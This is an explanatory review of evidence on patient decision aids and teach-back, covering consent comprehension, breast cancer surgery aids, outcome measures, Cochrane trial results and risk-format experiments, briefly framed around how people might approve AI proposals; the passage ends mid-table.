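# Patient decision aids and teach-back: how far they raise lay understanding, and whether similar tools could help people approve AI proposals

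## What decision aids and teach-back are and how understanding is measured

Patient decision aids and teach-back are two ways to help people understand a medical choice before they make it. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool that describes a decision and the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. In teach-back, a clinician explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words, corrects any errors and checks again. Researchers have tested both in randomized trials, typically against usual care, which may mean general information, an unrelated leaflet or nothing extra. The difference between the groups shows how much a well-made explanation adds to what a layperson knows. This matters outside medicine too, because people increasingly have to approve actions that an AI system proposes and that they could not have worked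 out themselves.

Decision aids and teach-back both serve informed consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of consent: voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and the decision itself. A doctor can complete the disclosure by reading out a form, even if the patient understands none of it. *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports that the law in most places also makes healthcare providers responsible for ensuring that patients understand their condition, every available test or treatment (including doing nothing), and the benefits and harms of each. The legal standard for which facts to cover has moved from what doctors agree to tell, to what a reasonable person in the patient's position would need,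 to what the individual patient considers important. Philosophers still dispute how much understanding valid consent needs.

Ordinary consent often produces little understanding, though one often-repeated set of figures overstates the evidence for this. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, write that only 54% of patients and research participants understood a study's aim, 50% its risks and 50% the process of randomization (assigning people to treatments by chance). They cite a review of studies from 1961 to 2006. But that review, *Informed consent* (2009), counted studies rather than people, so its figures don't show what share of patients understood. Understanding of the aim was adequate in 14 of 26 studies, of the risks in 8 of 16, and of randomization in 4 of 8. For surgery, overall understanding was adequate in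 only 6 of 21 studies.

The work of Tam and colleagues is the better source for that. They pooled 103 studies of people who had joined clinical trials and estimated that 69.6% understood the purpose, 67.0% the risks and side effects, and 52.1% randomization. Only 54.9% could name at least one risk. These shares had not risen in 30 years. So "about half" is about right for randomization but too low for purpose and risks. *The reality of informed consent*, a later review, found that the share of participants who understood that taking part was voluntary ranged from 53.6% in one study to 96% in another. Some participants were questioned as long as five years after consenting, so some of the poor understanding recorded in such surveys must be forgetting.

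### A decision aid for breast cancer surgery

Women with early breast cancer can often choose between two operations. Mastectomy removes the whole breast. Breast-conserving surgery, or lumpectomy, removes the cancer and some tissue around it, and radiation treatment usually follows. Survival is the same either way, so the better choice depends on how a woman weighs the other differences. Doctors call this kind of decision preference-sensitive.

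PeaceHealth's *Breast Cancer* is a five-page web-based decision aid for this choice, written by the staff of Ignite Healthwise and current as of January 2026.

According to the opening page, women live just as long after either operation. Breast-conserving surgery carries a slightly higher chance that cancer will come back in the same breast, and the radiation often causes fatigue. Mastectomy means a longer recovery and a higher risk of problems such as infection. The page also lists reasons a surgeon might advise mastectomy, for instance two tumors too far apart to remove through one cut.

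On the second page, a table compares the options, with rows for what is involved, the benefits, and the risks and side effects. It shows that mastectomy means a night in the hospital and three to six weeks before returning to a normal routine, while breast-conserving surgery means going home the same day but probably traveling for radiation every day for three to six weeks. Four short personal stories follow, two for each operation. In one, Ruby, 49, prefers mastectomy because she lives about 60 miles from the nearest cancer center and doesn't want to make the drive every day.

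The third page covers the woman's values with four pairs of opposed statements, such as "I really want to keep most of my breast" and "Keeping my breast is not that important to me". For each pair, she marks which side matters more to her and by how much. She can add her own reasons on blank lines. On the fourth page, she marks which operation she is leaning toward.

The last page is a quiz of four factual questions, with an explanation after each answer. She then rates how sure she feels, and the tool prints a summary for her to take to her doctor. It lists which option she is leaning toward, which facts she has understood and which she may need to review. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, the summary of a large review of trials, describes decision aids as a supplement to the consultation, not a replacement.

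The case for the values page is that clinicians guess badly at what patients care about. When researchers asked people to pick their top three goals in breast cancer surgery, 71% of clinicians but 7% of patients included keeping the breast, according to *Decision Quality*, a web page from Massachusetts General Hospital's Health Decision Sciences Center. The gap may be smaller, since Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring decision quality*, found that at least 30% of 440 women surveyed later, after having the surgery, put keeping the breast in their top three.

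Developers of decision aids work to a shared set of criteria, the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which grew out of an international consensus process among clinicians, patients and researchers. Under the IPDAS definition a good decision has two marks: the patient is informed, and the treatment matches what matters most to her. The required content follows from that. As Feldman-Stewart and colleagues set it out, an aid should cover:

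- how the condition is likely to develop without treatment;
- the procedures each option involves;
- the possible benefits of each option, with their likelihoods;
- the side effects and harms, with their severity and likelihoods;
- for a screening or diagnostic test, how often it gives false results and what happens after a positive one.

The standards also cover how developers build an aid and the evidence it uses, which should come from up-to-date, critically appraised research syntheses.

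Real aids vary in how much of this list they meet. The PeaceHealth tool covers procedures and side effects thoroughly, but it gives likelihoods in words ("slightly higher") and doesn't describe how the disease progresses without treatment. *Early stage breast cancer*, a picture-based aid for the same decision by Durand, Caldon and colleagues (2017), gives numbers: cancer returns in the breast for about 5 to 10 in 100 women within ten years, and 20 in 100 might need more surgery after a lumpectomy. It also differs from the PeaceHealth tool on a point of fact, stating that the chance of recurrence depends on the stage and character of the tumor rather than on the type of surgery.

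### Teach-back on the same decision

Clinicians are poor judges of whether patients have understood an explanation. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but 57% of the patients could state it correctly. Asking "Do you understand?" does little to correct this misjudgment, since a patient who has misunderstood will often say yes in good faith. In teach-back, the clinician instead asks the patient to explain the information in their own words. The method is also called "closing the loop" and, in some trials, "repeat back".

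Suppose a surgeon has just explained two operations to a patient. (The exchange is invented; the facts come from the PeaceHealth tool.) The surgeon says she wants to check how well she has explained things, and asks the patient to describe the choice as she would to her sister. The patient says she can keep her breast and have radiation, or have the breast removed, which is harder to recover from but gives her the best chance of staying alive. Most of this is right, but the last part is wrong and could decide her choice. The surgeon corrects only that point. She explains that women live just as long after either operation, but that cancer is slightly more likely to come back in the same breast if the patient keeps it, and she would then need a mastectomy. The surgeon then checks again with a new question, so that the patient can't just repeat what she has heard. She asks what the patient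 would say if her sister urged her to have the breast removed in order to live longer. The patient answers that it wouldn't make her live longer but would lower the odds of going through this twice, and the surgeon moves on.

Teach-to-goal is a stricter form of teach-back. The clinician or researcher fixes a list of questions in advance, explains again whatever the patient gets wrong, and repeats the test until every answer is right or the patient reaches a limit on attempts. For example, a patient might miss the radiation question on the decision aid's four-question quiz, hear that part explained again, and then answer all four correctly. Nishimura and colleagues describe an early version from 1983, in which elderly volunteers who got any question wrong took the quiz again, up to three times. Teach-to-goal removes most of the discretion that clinicians have in ordinary teach-back over what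 to ask and when an answer is good enough, and it leaves a record of who passed.

### Four ways to measure the result

A **knowledge score** is the percentage of factual questions about the decision that a person answers correctly. One question in the instrument that Sepucha and colleagues tested reads, "On average, which women with early breast cancer live longer?" The choices are women who have a mastectomy, women who have a lumpectomy and radiation, no difference, and not sure, which counts as wrong.

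A person who guesses blindly among the three definite answers will be right a third of the time, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily show knowledge. Even experts fall short of 100%, and clinicians who treat breast cancer averaged 87.7%. Women who had undergone the surgery about two and a half years earlier averaged 52.7%, and only 57% of them knew that survival was the same. Healthy women recruited from hospital staff did about as well, at 49.3%.

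A knowledge score also depends on the quality of its answer key. When asked which women have the higher chance of cancer returning in the treated breast, 22% of the clinicians chose "no difference", which is wrong according to the key. A patient who had learned from the aid by Durand and colleagues might well have been marked wrong on this question too.

**Accurate risk perception.** Respondents estimate a number, and their answer counts as correct if it falls within a set margin. In Massachusetts General Hospital's *Breast Reconstruction Decision Quality Worksheet* (2010), for example, they estimate how many of every 100 women will have a major complication within two years of breast reconstruction, choosing from four bands: fewer than 5, 5–15, 16–40 and more than 40. For the choice of operation, a researcher could ask how many women in 100 might need further surgery after a lumpectomy,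 take the figure of 20 from the picture-based aid, and accept anything from 15 to 25. The researcher chooses the margin, and a wider one can make respondents look better informed.

The **feeling uninformed** score measures how informed people think they are, without testing what they know. It comes from a longer questionnaire, the Decisional Conflict Scale. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) sets out the questionnaire and its scoring. People rate three statements from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The first is that they know what their options are, the second is "I know the benefits of each option", and the third is the same statement about harms. The researcher adds the three ratings, divides by 3 and multiplies by 25. A woman who agrees with the first two statements (1 point each) and neither agrees nor disagrees with the third (2 points) gets 4 ÷ 3 × 25, or about 33. Lower scores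 are better, so a successful tool produces a negative difference. The patient in the teach-back example could have scored 0, the best possible score, before the surgeon corrected her.

**Values-choice match** measures whether an informed person chose the option that fits what she said mattered to her. In breast cancer surgery, for example, one question asks a woman to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to her to keep her breast. Sepucha and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each woman's probability of having a mastectomy from her ratings and the stage of her cancer. A woman counted as matched if she had a mastectomy and the model put that probability at 50% or more, or if she had a lumpectomy and the model put it below 50%. In total, 89% of the women matched. The researchers fitted the model to the same women's choices, so this figure partly measures how well the model fits,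 and they advise interpreting it for groups, not individuals.

It also leaves out whether the woman knew the facts. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), trials of decision aids most often use the multidimensional measure of informed choice instead, which combines a person's knowledge, their attitude to the option and whether they took it up. Any combined measure needs a cut-off for "informed". The MGH Health Decision Sciences Center notes that researchers often set it at the average knowledge score of people who have used a decision aid. This standard is relative, so if scores spread evenly around the average, about half of those who used the aid will fall short of it.

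### Reading the numbers

Take an invented trial in which 100 women receive a decision aid and 100 receive usual care.

| Measure | Decision aid | Usual care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score | 65 | 55 | Mean difference: +10 points |
| Women with accurate risk perception | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | Risk ratio: 2.0 |
| Average score for feeling uninformed | 20 | 30 | Mean difference: −10 points |

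A mean difference is one group's average minus the other's. On a ten-question quiz, a difference of +10 points is an average of one more correct answer per woman. The 55 in the usual care column is the baseline knowledge, meaning what people know without the tool. It matters as much as the difference because, even after a 10-point gain, the women with the aid got 35% of the questions wrong. Researchers normally add a 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. If individual scores had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they scatter around the average) of 20 points, the interval here would run from about 4.5 to 15.5.

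A risk ratio is the share of people with an outcome in one group divided by the share in the other. Despite the name, the outcome may be a good one. The ratio is 2.0 if the shares are 40 in 100 and 20 in 100, but also if they are 4 in 100 and 2 in 100. A doubling therefore means little without the starting share, and in this trial 60 of the 100 women who used the aid still got the risk wrong.

The standardized mean difference allows comparison of trials that used different tests. It is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation, so it has no units. A difference of ten points with a standard deviation of 20 gives 0.5. Nishimura and colleagues used this measure to pool studies of consent whose questionnaires differed widely. The result doesn't show how many questions anyone got right, and it depends on how much scores vary among the people in the trial. If the scores of the women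 in the example had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 10, the same ten points would have given 1.0.

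## What 209 randomized trials of decision aids found

One review collects most of the evidence on decision aids. Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, first issued it in 2003. For the latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), Stacey, Lewis and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2022 and found 209 randomized trials with a total of 107,698 participants. Of those trials, 104 were new since the 2017 edition.

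The aids covered 71 decisions, most often cardiovascular treatment (22 trials), colorectal cancer screening (17) and breast cancer treatment (15). About half of the trials took place in the United States, according to Henrard (2024) in *Utiliser des outils d’aide à la décision pour les patients*, an appraisal of the review for Belgian doctors. Paper was the most common format (89 aids), ahead of computer programs (70). In the previous edition of the review, which has the same title, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) noted that about nine in ten aids gave the probabilities of outcomes, but only 57% had an explicit values exercise like the paired statements in the PeaceHealth tool.

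Usual care in the comparison groups ranged from a risk assessment or a summary of a clinical guideline to nothing. The pooled results therefore show how much better an aid does than whatever patients would otherwise have had.

The reviewers included only trials in which participants faced a real decision, for themselves, for a child or for a relative who couldn't decide. They excluded trials that compared one aid with another, decisions about entering a clinical trial, and tools for obtaining consent to a single recommended option. The last exclusion limits how far the results apply to AI, because a person who approves an AI system's proposal often has only one recommendation to accept or refuse.

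The reviewers rated the certainty of each result using GRADE, a standard scheme with four levels. "High" means that further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and "moderate" means that it is likely to have an important impact on that confidence and may change the estimate. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials are biased, imprecise or inconsistent with one another, if they address the question only indirectly, or if unfavorable trials seem to have gone unpublished.

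### How much people learned

The table gives the main results of the 2024 edition, with the 2017 estimates for comparison.

| Outcome | Usual care | Decision aid | Effect in 2024 (95% confidence interval) | Trials in 2024 | Effect in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score | 55.6 | 67.5 | +11.90 points (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 | +13.27 points |
| Accurate risk perception, per 1,000 people | 281 | 532 | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 2.10 |
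| Values-choice match, per 1,000 people | 295 | 481 | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 2.06 |
| Left the decision to the clinician, per 1,000 people | 257 | 188 | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 0.68 |

The gain in knowledge equals a little more than one extra correct answer on a ten-question quiz. Henrard reports a higher average score for usual care, 58.6, and 70.3 for the aid groups. In both sets of figures, people who had used an aid still got about three in ten questions wrong.

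Risk perception started lower and improved more in relative terms. The share of people with an accurate idea of the risks nearly doubled, but 468 in every 1,000 who used an aid still got them wrong. In the 2017 edition, the reviewers averaged the shares of correct answers when researchers asked about several risks, so the figure doesn't mean that half the people got every risk right.

The figures in the third column don't equal those in the second multiplied by the risk ratio. For risk perception, 281 times 1.94 is 545, not 532, and for the values-choice match, 295 times 1.75 is 516, not 481. The figures in the 2017 edition do match (269 × 2.10 = 565), because the reviewers calculated the aid-group figures this way. The most likely explanation is that in 2024 they reported the shares they had observed across all the aid groups, whereas the risk ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in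 the separate trials.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. In a trial with 1,000 people per group, 30% have accurate risk perception under usual care and 45% with an aid, a ratio of 1.5. In a second trial with 100 people per group, the shares are 10% and 30%, a ratio of 3. Combining the people from both trials gives 28.2% and 43.6%, a ratio of 1.55. Averaging the two ratios with equal weight, on the logarithmic scale that such analyses use, gives about 2.1. The reviewers' random-effects model gives small trials more weight than a simple headcount does, especially when trials disagree. For the values-choice match, the observed 481 is the more cautious figure.

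All three effects on what people knew and chose were smaller in the 2024 edition than in 2017. The knowledge gain had been steady until then, at 13.34 points in the 2014 edition and 13.27 in 2017. The 2017 figure came from 52 trials and the 2024 figure from 107. The newer trials averaged about 10.6 points by a rough calculation, which assumes that all the older trials carried over and that every trial counted equally. The 2017 and 2024 confidence intervals overlap, and the 2024 reviewers report that the older and newer trials found effects in the same direction.

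People also felt better informed. On the 100-point scale for feeling uninformed, those who used an aid scored 10.02 points lower than the comparison groups (58 trials), and on a similar scale for being unclear about their own values, they scored 7.86 points lower. According to the 2017 edition, scores of 25 or below are associated with following through on a decision and scores above 38 with putting it off, so a ten-point drop covers most of the gap between those thresholds. But the comparison groups' average scores for feeling uninformed ranged from 11.1 to 61.1 across trials, and in the trial with the lowest average, an aid had almost no room to lower the score.

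### Whether choices fit what mattered to people

With decision aids, the number of people whose choices matched their values rose from 295 to 481 per 1,000. This looks like the most important result in the review, since decision aids are meant to help people choose what suits them, but it is also the hardest to interpret.

Most of the trials behind this result used the multidimensional measure of informed choice. For example, a man deciding whether to have a screening test answers a knowledge quiz, rates his attitude to the test, and then has the test or declines it. His choice counts as informed if he scores above the midpoint on the quiz and his action matches his attitude. It doesn't count if he wants the test and has it but got only four of ten questions right, or if he got every question right but has the test despite disliking the idea of it.

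A higher score on this measure can therefore come from better knowledge alone. Suppose that 80% of people in both groups act in line with their attitude, and that an aid raises the share who pass the quiz from 37% to 60%. If passing the quiz and acting on one's attitude are unrelated, the share who make an informed choice rises from about 30% to 48%. These figures are almost the same as the pooled results, even though the aid in this example did not bring choices closer to values.

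Some evidence suggests that this is what happened. Stacey and colleagues found six trials, up to 2015, in which researchers measured the match between people's values and choices without a knowledge test. These showed no overall difference between people with an aid and people without one, although in one trial the match improved faster at first in the aid group. The reviewers couldn't pool the six trials because of how their results were reported, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids*, a meta-analysis of aids for breast reconstruction, similarly concluded that the aids may improve knowledge but have no effect on informed choice, though it rated the evidence on informed choice as very low in certainty.

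Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to measure the match. Eight of the ten trials in the 2017 pooled result used the multidimensional measure. The ninth required a knowledge score of at least 60% and ratings that fitted the choice. The tenth required a score of at least 66% and used a statistical model to predict choices, much as Sepucha and colleagues did for breast cancer surgery. Two of the ten trials recorded only what people said they would choose. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, an overview of earlier reviews, shows that reviewers also differ in whether they assess informed consent, informed choice, informed decision making or decision quality.

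For these reasons, the 2017 reviewers rated the evidence on the match as low in certainty. The 2024 reviewers raised the rating to moderate. Cochrane explains in its plain-language summary that the rating is no higher because only 21 of the 209 trials supplied results, and Henrard cites the risk of publication bias. The two concerns are related, because successful trials may be overrepresented among the few with usable results.

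### Whether people chose differently

The 2017 edition has the fullest figures on what people chose. People given an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery (risk ratio 0.86; 18 trials, 3,844 people). The confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00, so the result just missed statistical significance. It became significant (0.84, interval 0.73 to 0.97) after the reviewers removed one trial, in which an aid had made women with a high genetic risk of breast cancer more likely to choose preventive mastectomy. Removing a trial that points the other way is weak grounds for claiming an effect, but the two estimates are nearly the same.

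The largest fall was in the rate of mastectomy among patients choosing between operations for breast cancer. Researchers randomized 27 surgeons to use an aid during the consultation or to practice as usual, and the mastectomy rate was 74% lower with the aid. Most other trials of surgical decisions were too small to show a difference on their own.

Aids also made men less likely to choose prostate-specific antigen (PSA) screening, a blood test for prostate cancer that can lead to treating tumors that would never have caused harm. The risk ratio was 0.88 (10 trials, 3,996 men). If 50 of every 100 men had the test under usual care, about 44 would have it after using an aid.

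People with diabetes, by contrast, were more likely to start a new medication if they used an aid, with a risk ratio of 1.65. But this estimate comes from only four trials with 447 people, none of which found a clear difference by itself, and the interval is wide, from 1.06 to 2.56.

Some single trials found larger changes. Among people in an emergency department with chest pain, 58% of those who used an aid had a cardiac stress test, compared with 77% of those who received usual care. In a very small trial on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, 4 of 16 people started the blood thinner warfarin after using an aid, compared with 15 of 16 whose doctors followed practice recommendations. The reviewers found no difference for many other decisions, including drugs for high blood pressure, prenatal testing, chemotherapy for breast cancer and the measles vaccine for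 infants. According to Henrard, the pooled trials still showed less elective surgery and less prostate screening by 2024. They also showed more screening for colorectal cancer, for which the 2017 result had been unclear.

Stacey and colleagues suggest that decision aids correct both overuse and underuse. Under usual care, some people choose an operation because they overestimate its benefits, don't appreciate its harms or haven't heard of the alternatives. Fewer choose it once they know more. Where clinicians had rarely offered an option, such as preventive mastectomy for women at high genetic risk, more people choose it after using an aid. This would explain why aids lead more people to choose some options and fewer to choose others.

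But a badly balanced aid could produce the same pattern. A leaflet that dwelt on the harms of surgery would also reduce the number of operations, whether or not its readers were choosing better. One of the PSA trials has some evidence that men did choose better with the aid, because their choices matched their level of concern about prostate cancer more closely. Among men who used the aid, those who declined the test rated their concern lower than those who asked for it, whereas under usual care the two groups were about equally concerned.

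A direct test would measure whether people later had the outcomes they wanted and avoided the ones they feared. None of the 105 trials in the 2017 edition did this. Most were also too small to detect important differences in choice, so a finding of "no difference" for a particular drug or vaccine may only reflect small sample sizes.

### Regret, passivity and time with the clinician

In 22 trials with 3,707 people, the 2024 reviewers did not find that decision aids reduced regret, which might be expected to fall if aids led to better choices. Weeks or months after the decision, people rated their regret on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores were 1.23 points lower in the aid groups, with a confidence interval from 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher. This is good evidence that aids don't noticeably increase regret, as they might by making people dwell on the option they turned down.

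The trials provide less evidence about whether the choices were better. Average regret was only about 15 points under usual care, so aids had little room to reduce it. Satisfaction likewise had little room to rise, with median scores in the 2017 edition of 82.5% for the aid groups and 80.0% for usual care. Stacey and colleagues add that after making a decision, people may be more comfortable saying they are satisfied than admitting doubts. Only one of the seven trials of regret in the 2017 edition found less regret with an aid, among women deciding about breast cancer surgery who were asked four and ten months later.

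According to Henrard, 25 trials measured how closely people stuck to their choices. Decision aids made no significant difference in 20 of them and helped in the other five.

Aids had a clearer effect on who made the decision. With an aid, 188 per 1,000 people left it to the clinician, compared with 257 without one. In the 2017 figures, more people reported making the decision themselves (risk ratio 1.28). The share who said they had made it jointly with the clinician didn't rise (0.95, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.10), even though many clinicians adopt aids to promote shared decisions.

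Knudsen, Søndergaard and colleagues (2026) used 36 of the same 209 trials to examine how decision aids affect conversations between patients and clinicians. When patients used an aid before the visit, 68.6% discussed the decision with their clinician, compared with 50.2% under usual care. When clinicians used one during the visit, observers scored how well they involved the patient about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale. Patients' own ratings of their involvement showed no clear difference in either case, although few trials had collected them. Observers may notice things that patients miss, or they may have known which consultations included an aid and scored them generously. Knudsen and colleagues rated two of the trials as having a high risk of bias because the observers did know.

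Consultations were only 1.5 minutes longer when the clinician used the aid with the patient (8 trials, 2,702 people). When patients used it beforehand, the reviewers found no difference in length, but the five trials included only 420 people, and the confidence interval ran from almost eight minutes shorter to nearly two minutes longer. A demanding aid can add much more time. In one of the atrial fibrillation trials, patients worked through a computer program that used a formal method to elicit their preferences, and consultations took 23 minutes longer.

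### How far to trust the averages

Participants in these trials usually know whether they have received a decision aid. The 2024 reviewers couldn't tell from the reports how well researchers had dealt with this in 161 of the 209 trials, and they rated 34 trials as having a high risk of bias on at least one count. The results for feeling uninformed and for passivity are more susceptible to bias from this lack of blinding than the results for knowledge. A woman given a careful booklet may say she feels well informed partly out of politeness, but politeness won't help her answer a question about how many women in 100 need a second operation.

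Other bias could have made the effects look smaller. In two trials in the 2017 edition, the same doctors saw patients from both groups before the researchers measured the outcomes, so anything the doctors learned from the aid could have reached the comparison group. When the 2017 reviewers left out all 12 trials with a high risk of bias, the results stayed the same overall.

The knowledge tests raise a more serious concern. As Stacey and colleagues explain, researchers based the tests on information in the aid itself and usually gave them soon after people had used it. People in the comparison group had to answer questions about facts that nobody may have told them. This is fair if patients need those facts, and they often do. But the 11.9 points measure how much of an aid's content people take in and can recall shortly afterwards, and they may overstate how much better people understand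 the decision as a whole. The reviewers' choice of comparisons also favors the aids, because when a trial had several groups, they used the two with the strongest contrast.

The questionnaires also differ from trial to trial. Ten points on a test of basic vaccine facts count the same in the average as ten points on a test of the odds of complications from heart surgery, though they may represent quite different amounts of learning.

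In the 2017 review, 46 of the 52 trials showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge, so there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. The size of the gain varied far more than chance would explain (heterogeneity). Some variation is expected because the comparison groups' average scores ranged from 27.0 to 85.2. The interval from 10.60 to 13.19 is the uncertainty in the average gain across all the trials, and a new aid for a new decision could produce a gain well outside it. The 2017 reviewers caution that a pooled effect may not apply to any specific condition.

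The "high" grade makes it reasonable to be highly certain that aids raise knowledge, but not equally certain that a given aid will raise it by 12 points. The reviewers had decided in advance to judge inconsistency mainly by whether effects pointed in the same direction, not by whether they were similar in size, so they didn't lower the grade for knowledge despite the heterogeneity.

### A newer analysis of cancer patients

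A different team reached a larger estimate but gave it a much lower grade. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, searched for trials up to November 2025 and found 30, with 4,303 adult cancer patients. Fifteen of these trials, with 2,121 patients, measured knowledge. Their pooled standardized mean difference was 0.91 (interval 0.49 to 1.33). The aids also reduced decisional conflict, a wider scale that includes feeling uninformed, by 0.23 standard deviations. Satisfaction didn't change (0.03, interval −0.42 to 0.48).

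If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the invented trial in the previous section, 0.91 standard deviations would be about 18 points on the quiz, 50% more than in the Cochrane review. The two results would agree if the standard deviation were about 13 points.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the larger figure. Researchers had measured knowledge with 13 different tests. The I-squared statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between trial results goes beyond chance, was 95%, and anything above 75% counts as high. Chen and colleagues lowered the grade for such inconsistency and rated the evidence on knowledge as low, though their table of ratings explains only one of the two steps down from high. Even so, their rating differs from Cochrane's "high" largely because the two teams differ in how they treat trials that agree on the direction of an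 effect but not its size.

The standardized difference was 0.47 for brochures, 0.54 for mixed formats, such as a video with a leaflet, and 2.43 for web-based aids, with an interval from 1.22 to 3.64. That interval lies entirely above the other two, whose upper limits are 0.87 for brochures and 0.74 for mixed formats, although Chen and colleagues write that the intervals overlap substantially. With a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 2.43 would mean a gain of nearly 49 points, which would take the average patient from the Cochrane average of 55.6% to above 100%. A few trials with extreme results, or with unusually little spread in their scores, probably account for much of the 2.43 and therefore for some of the overall 0.91.

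Missing trials may also have raised the estimate. A statistical test suggested publication bias for knowledge (p = 0.003). Chen and colleagues then applied a correction that estimates the result with the missing trials included. They report that it added 15 trials to the 15 they had found, but the corrected interval, 0.486 to 1.327, matches the original to one more decimal place. Adding that many unfavorable trials should have lowered the estimate, so the correction probably added none and offers little reassurance.

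The cancer analysis agrees with Cochrane on the direction of the effect, in patients who face some of the hardest decisions in medicine. The Cochrane estimate of about 12 points is a better guide to the size of the effect, because it draws on 107 trials and is expressed in correct answers.

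## Experiments on how to show risks and options

Decision aids nearly double the share of people with an accurate idea of the risks. But a trial that compares a whole aid with usual care can't show which part of the aid caused the improvement. To find out, researchers give different groups the same facts and change one feature of the presentation, such as writing "rare" in place of a number.

*Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared 35 IPDAS recommendations with the results of such experiments. The evidence came from the researchers' own Making Numbers Meaningful review, which covers 1,119 findings about health probabilities from 316 papers. Support was strong for several recommendations, including avoiding verbal terms and relative risks, and using the same denominator throughout. It was weaker for others, such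 as adding labels showing whether a number is high or low. None of the evidence contradicted the standards.

The review grades evidence by how credible and consistent the findings are, so a "strong" grade doesn't mean a large effect. Most of the strong evidence concerns how big a risk seems to people or what they intend to do about it. Studies of whether people understand the risk correctly were usually too few or too different from one another to support a firm conclusion. The effect sizes below therefore come mainly from single experiments.

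### Words and numbers

The European Commission's scale for side effects defines "common" as a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, but most people take the word to mean a much higher chance. In the experiment in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, participants who read only that an effect was "very common" put its chance at 74.9% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at 53.7%. With the number, the average error fell from 35.8 points to 17.7.

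The gap was wider for a less likely side effect. Participants who read "common" estimated 67.5%, and those who read "common, 10 out of 100" estimated 33.6%. Adding the number more than halved the average error, but the second group's estimate was still more than three times the stated rate. The word "common" may have kept their estimates high, but no group saw the number alone, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

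*Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomized trials of written health information and found that common verbal terms led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in all twelve findings on the Commission's terms. Other words led to overestimates in some cases and underestimates in others, so a developer can't correct for the error by choosing a milder word. The PeaceHealth aid describes the chance of recurrence as "slightly higher", so readers have to guess the number.

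A number can be vague too. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* points out that "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" doesn't specify whose chance it is or over what period. The wording "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" includes both.

### Percentages, frequencies and denominators

Presenting a single risk as "10%" or "10 in 100" seems to make little difference. Ancker and colleagues describe five findings on this comparison, and none showed a difference in how likely the event seemed. Other experiments have found differences, but in opposite directions. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, participants rated frequencies as riskier than the equivalent percentages when the number was shown alone. In *From numerical to empathy*, estimates for unlikely events were 13.8 points higher with percentages than with frequencies,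 though the confidence interval was 3.1 to 24.5.

The "1 in X" format has a more consistent effect. People tend to see "1 in 10" as a bigger risk than "10 in 100", as 16 of the 22 findings collected by Ancker and colleagues showed. The format also makes risks harder to compare, because 1 in 50 is a smaller risk than 1 in 25 even though 50 is the larger number. Writing them as 20 in 1,000 and 40 in 1,000 removes this difficulty. Ancker, Benda and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better when denominators match (*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, 2025).

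Frequencies help most when a reader has to combine several numbers, as in working out what a positive test result means. Suppose 1% of people have a cancer, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of people without the cancer. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the cancer, but many people conclude that they very probably have it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued for natural frequencies, which present the same facts as counts from one group. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the cancer and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without it, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the cancer.

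People can do much better on problems of this kind when the numbers are given as frequencies rather than probabilities. In *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis*, 39% of participants answered correctly with frequencies and 14% with probabilities. When the numbers in the problem didn't match what participants had experienced, the shares fell to 9% and 2%. But in *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?*, which used a similar problem about internet security, about 14.5% were correct with either format. Most participants got the answer wrong in every case, so it is safer for an aid to state the answer than to expect readers to work it out.

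*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) finds strong evidence that working out the difference between two risks is also easier with frequencies. But it also describes a large study in which people answered questions about differences better when a table gave percentages. The best format for looking up figures in a table may not be the best for doing arithmetic with them.

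### One screening program in three formats

In an invented example, 5 of every 1,000 people who skip screening for a cancer die of it within ten years, compared with 4 of every 1,000 who attend. Screening also leads doctors to treat 5 of the 1,000 who attend for tumors that would never have harmed them.

| Format | What the reader sees | What the reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | "Screening cuts deaths from this cancer by 20%" | It depends on the starting risk the reader assumes. Someone who thinks that 10 in 100 people die of this cancer would expect screening to save 2 in 100, which is 20 times the real benefit. |
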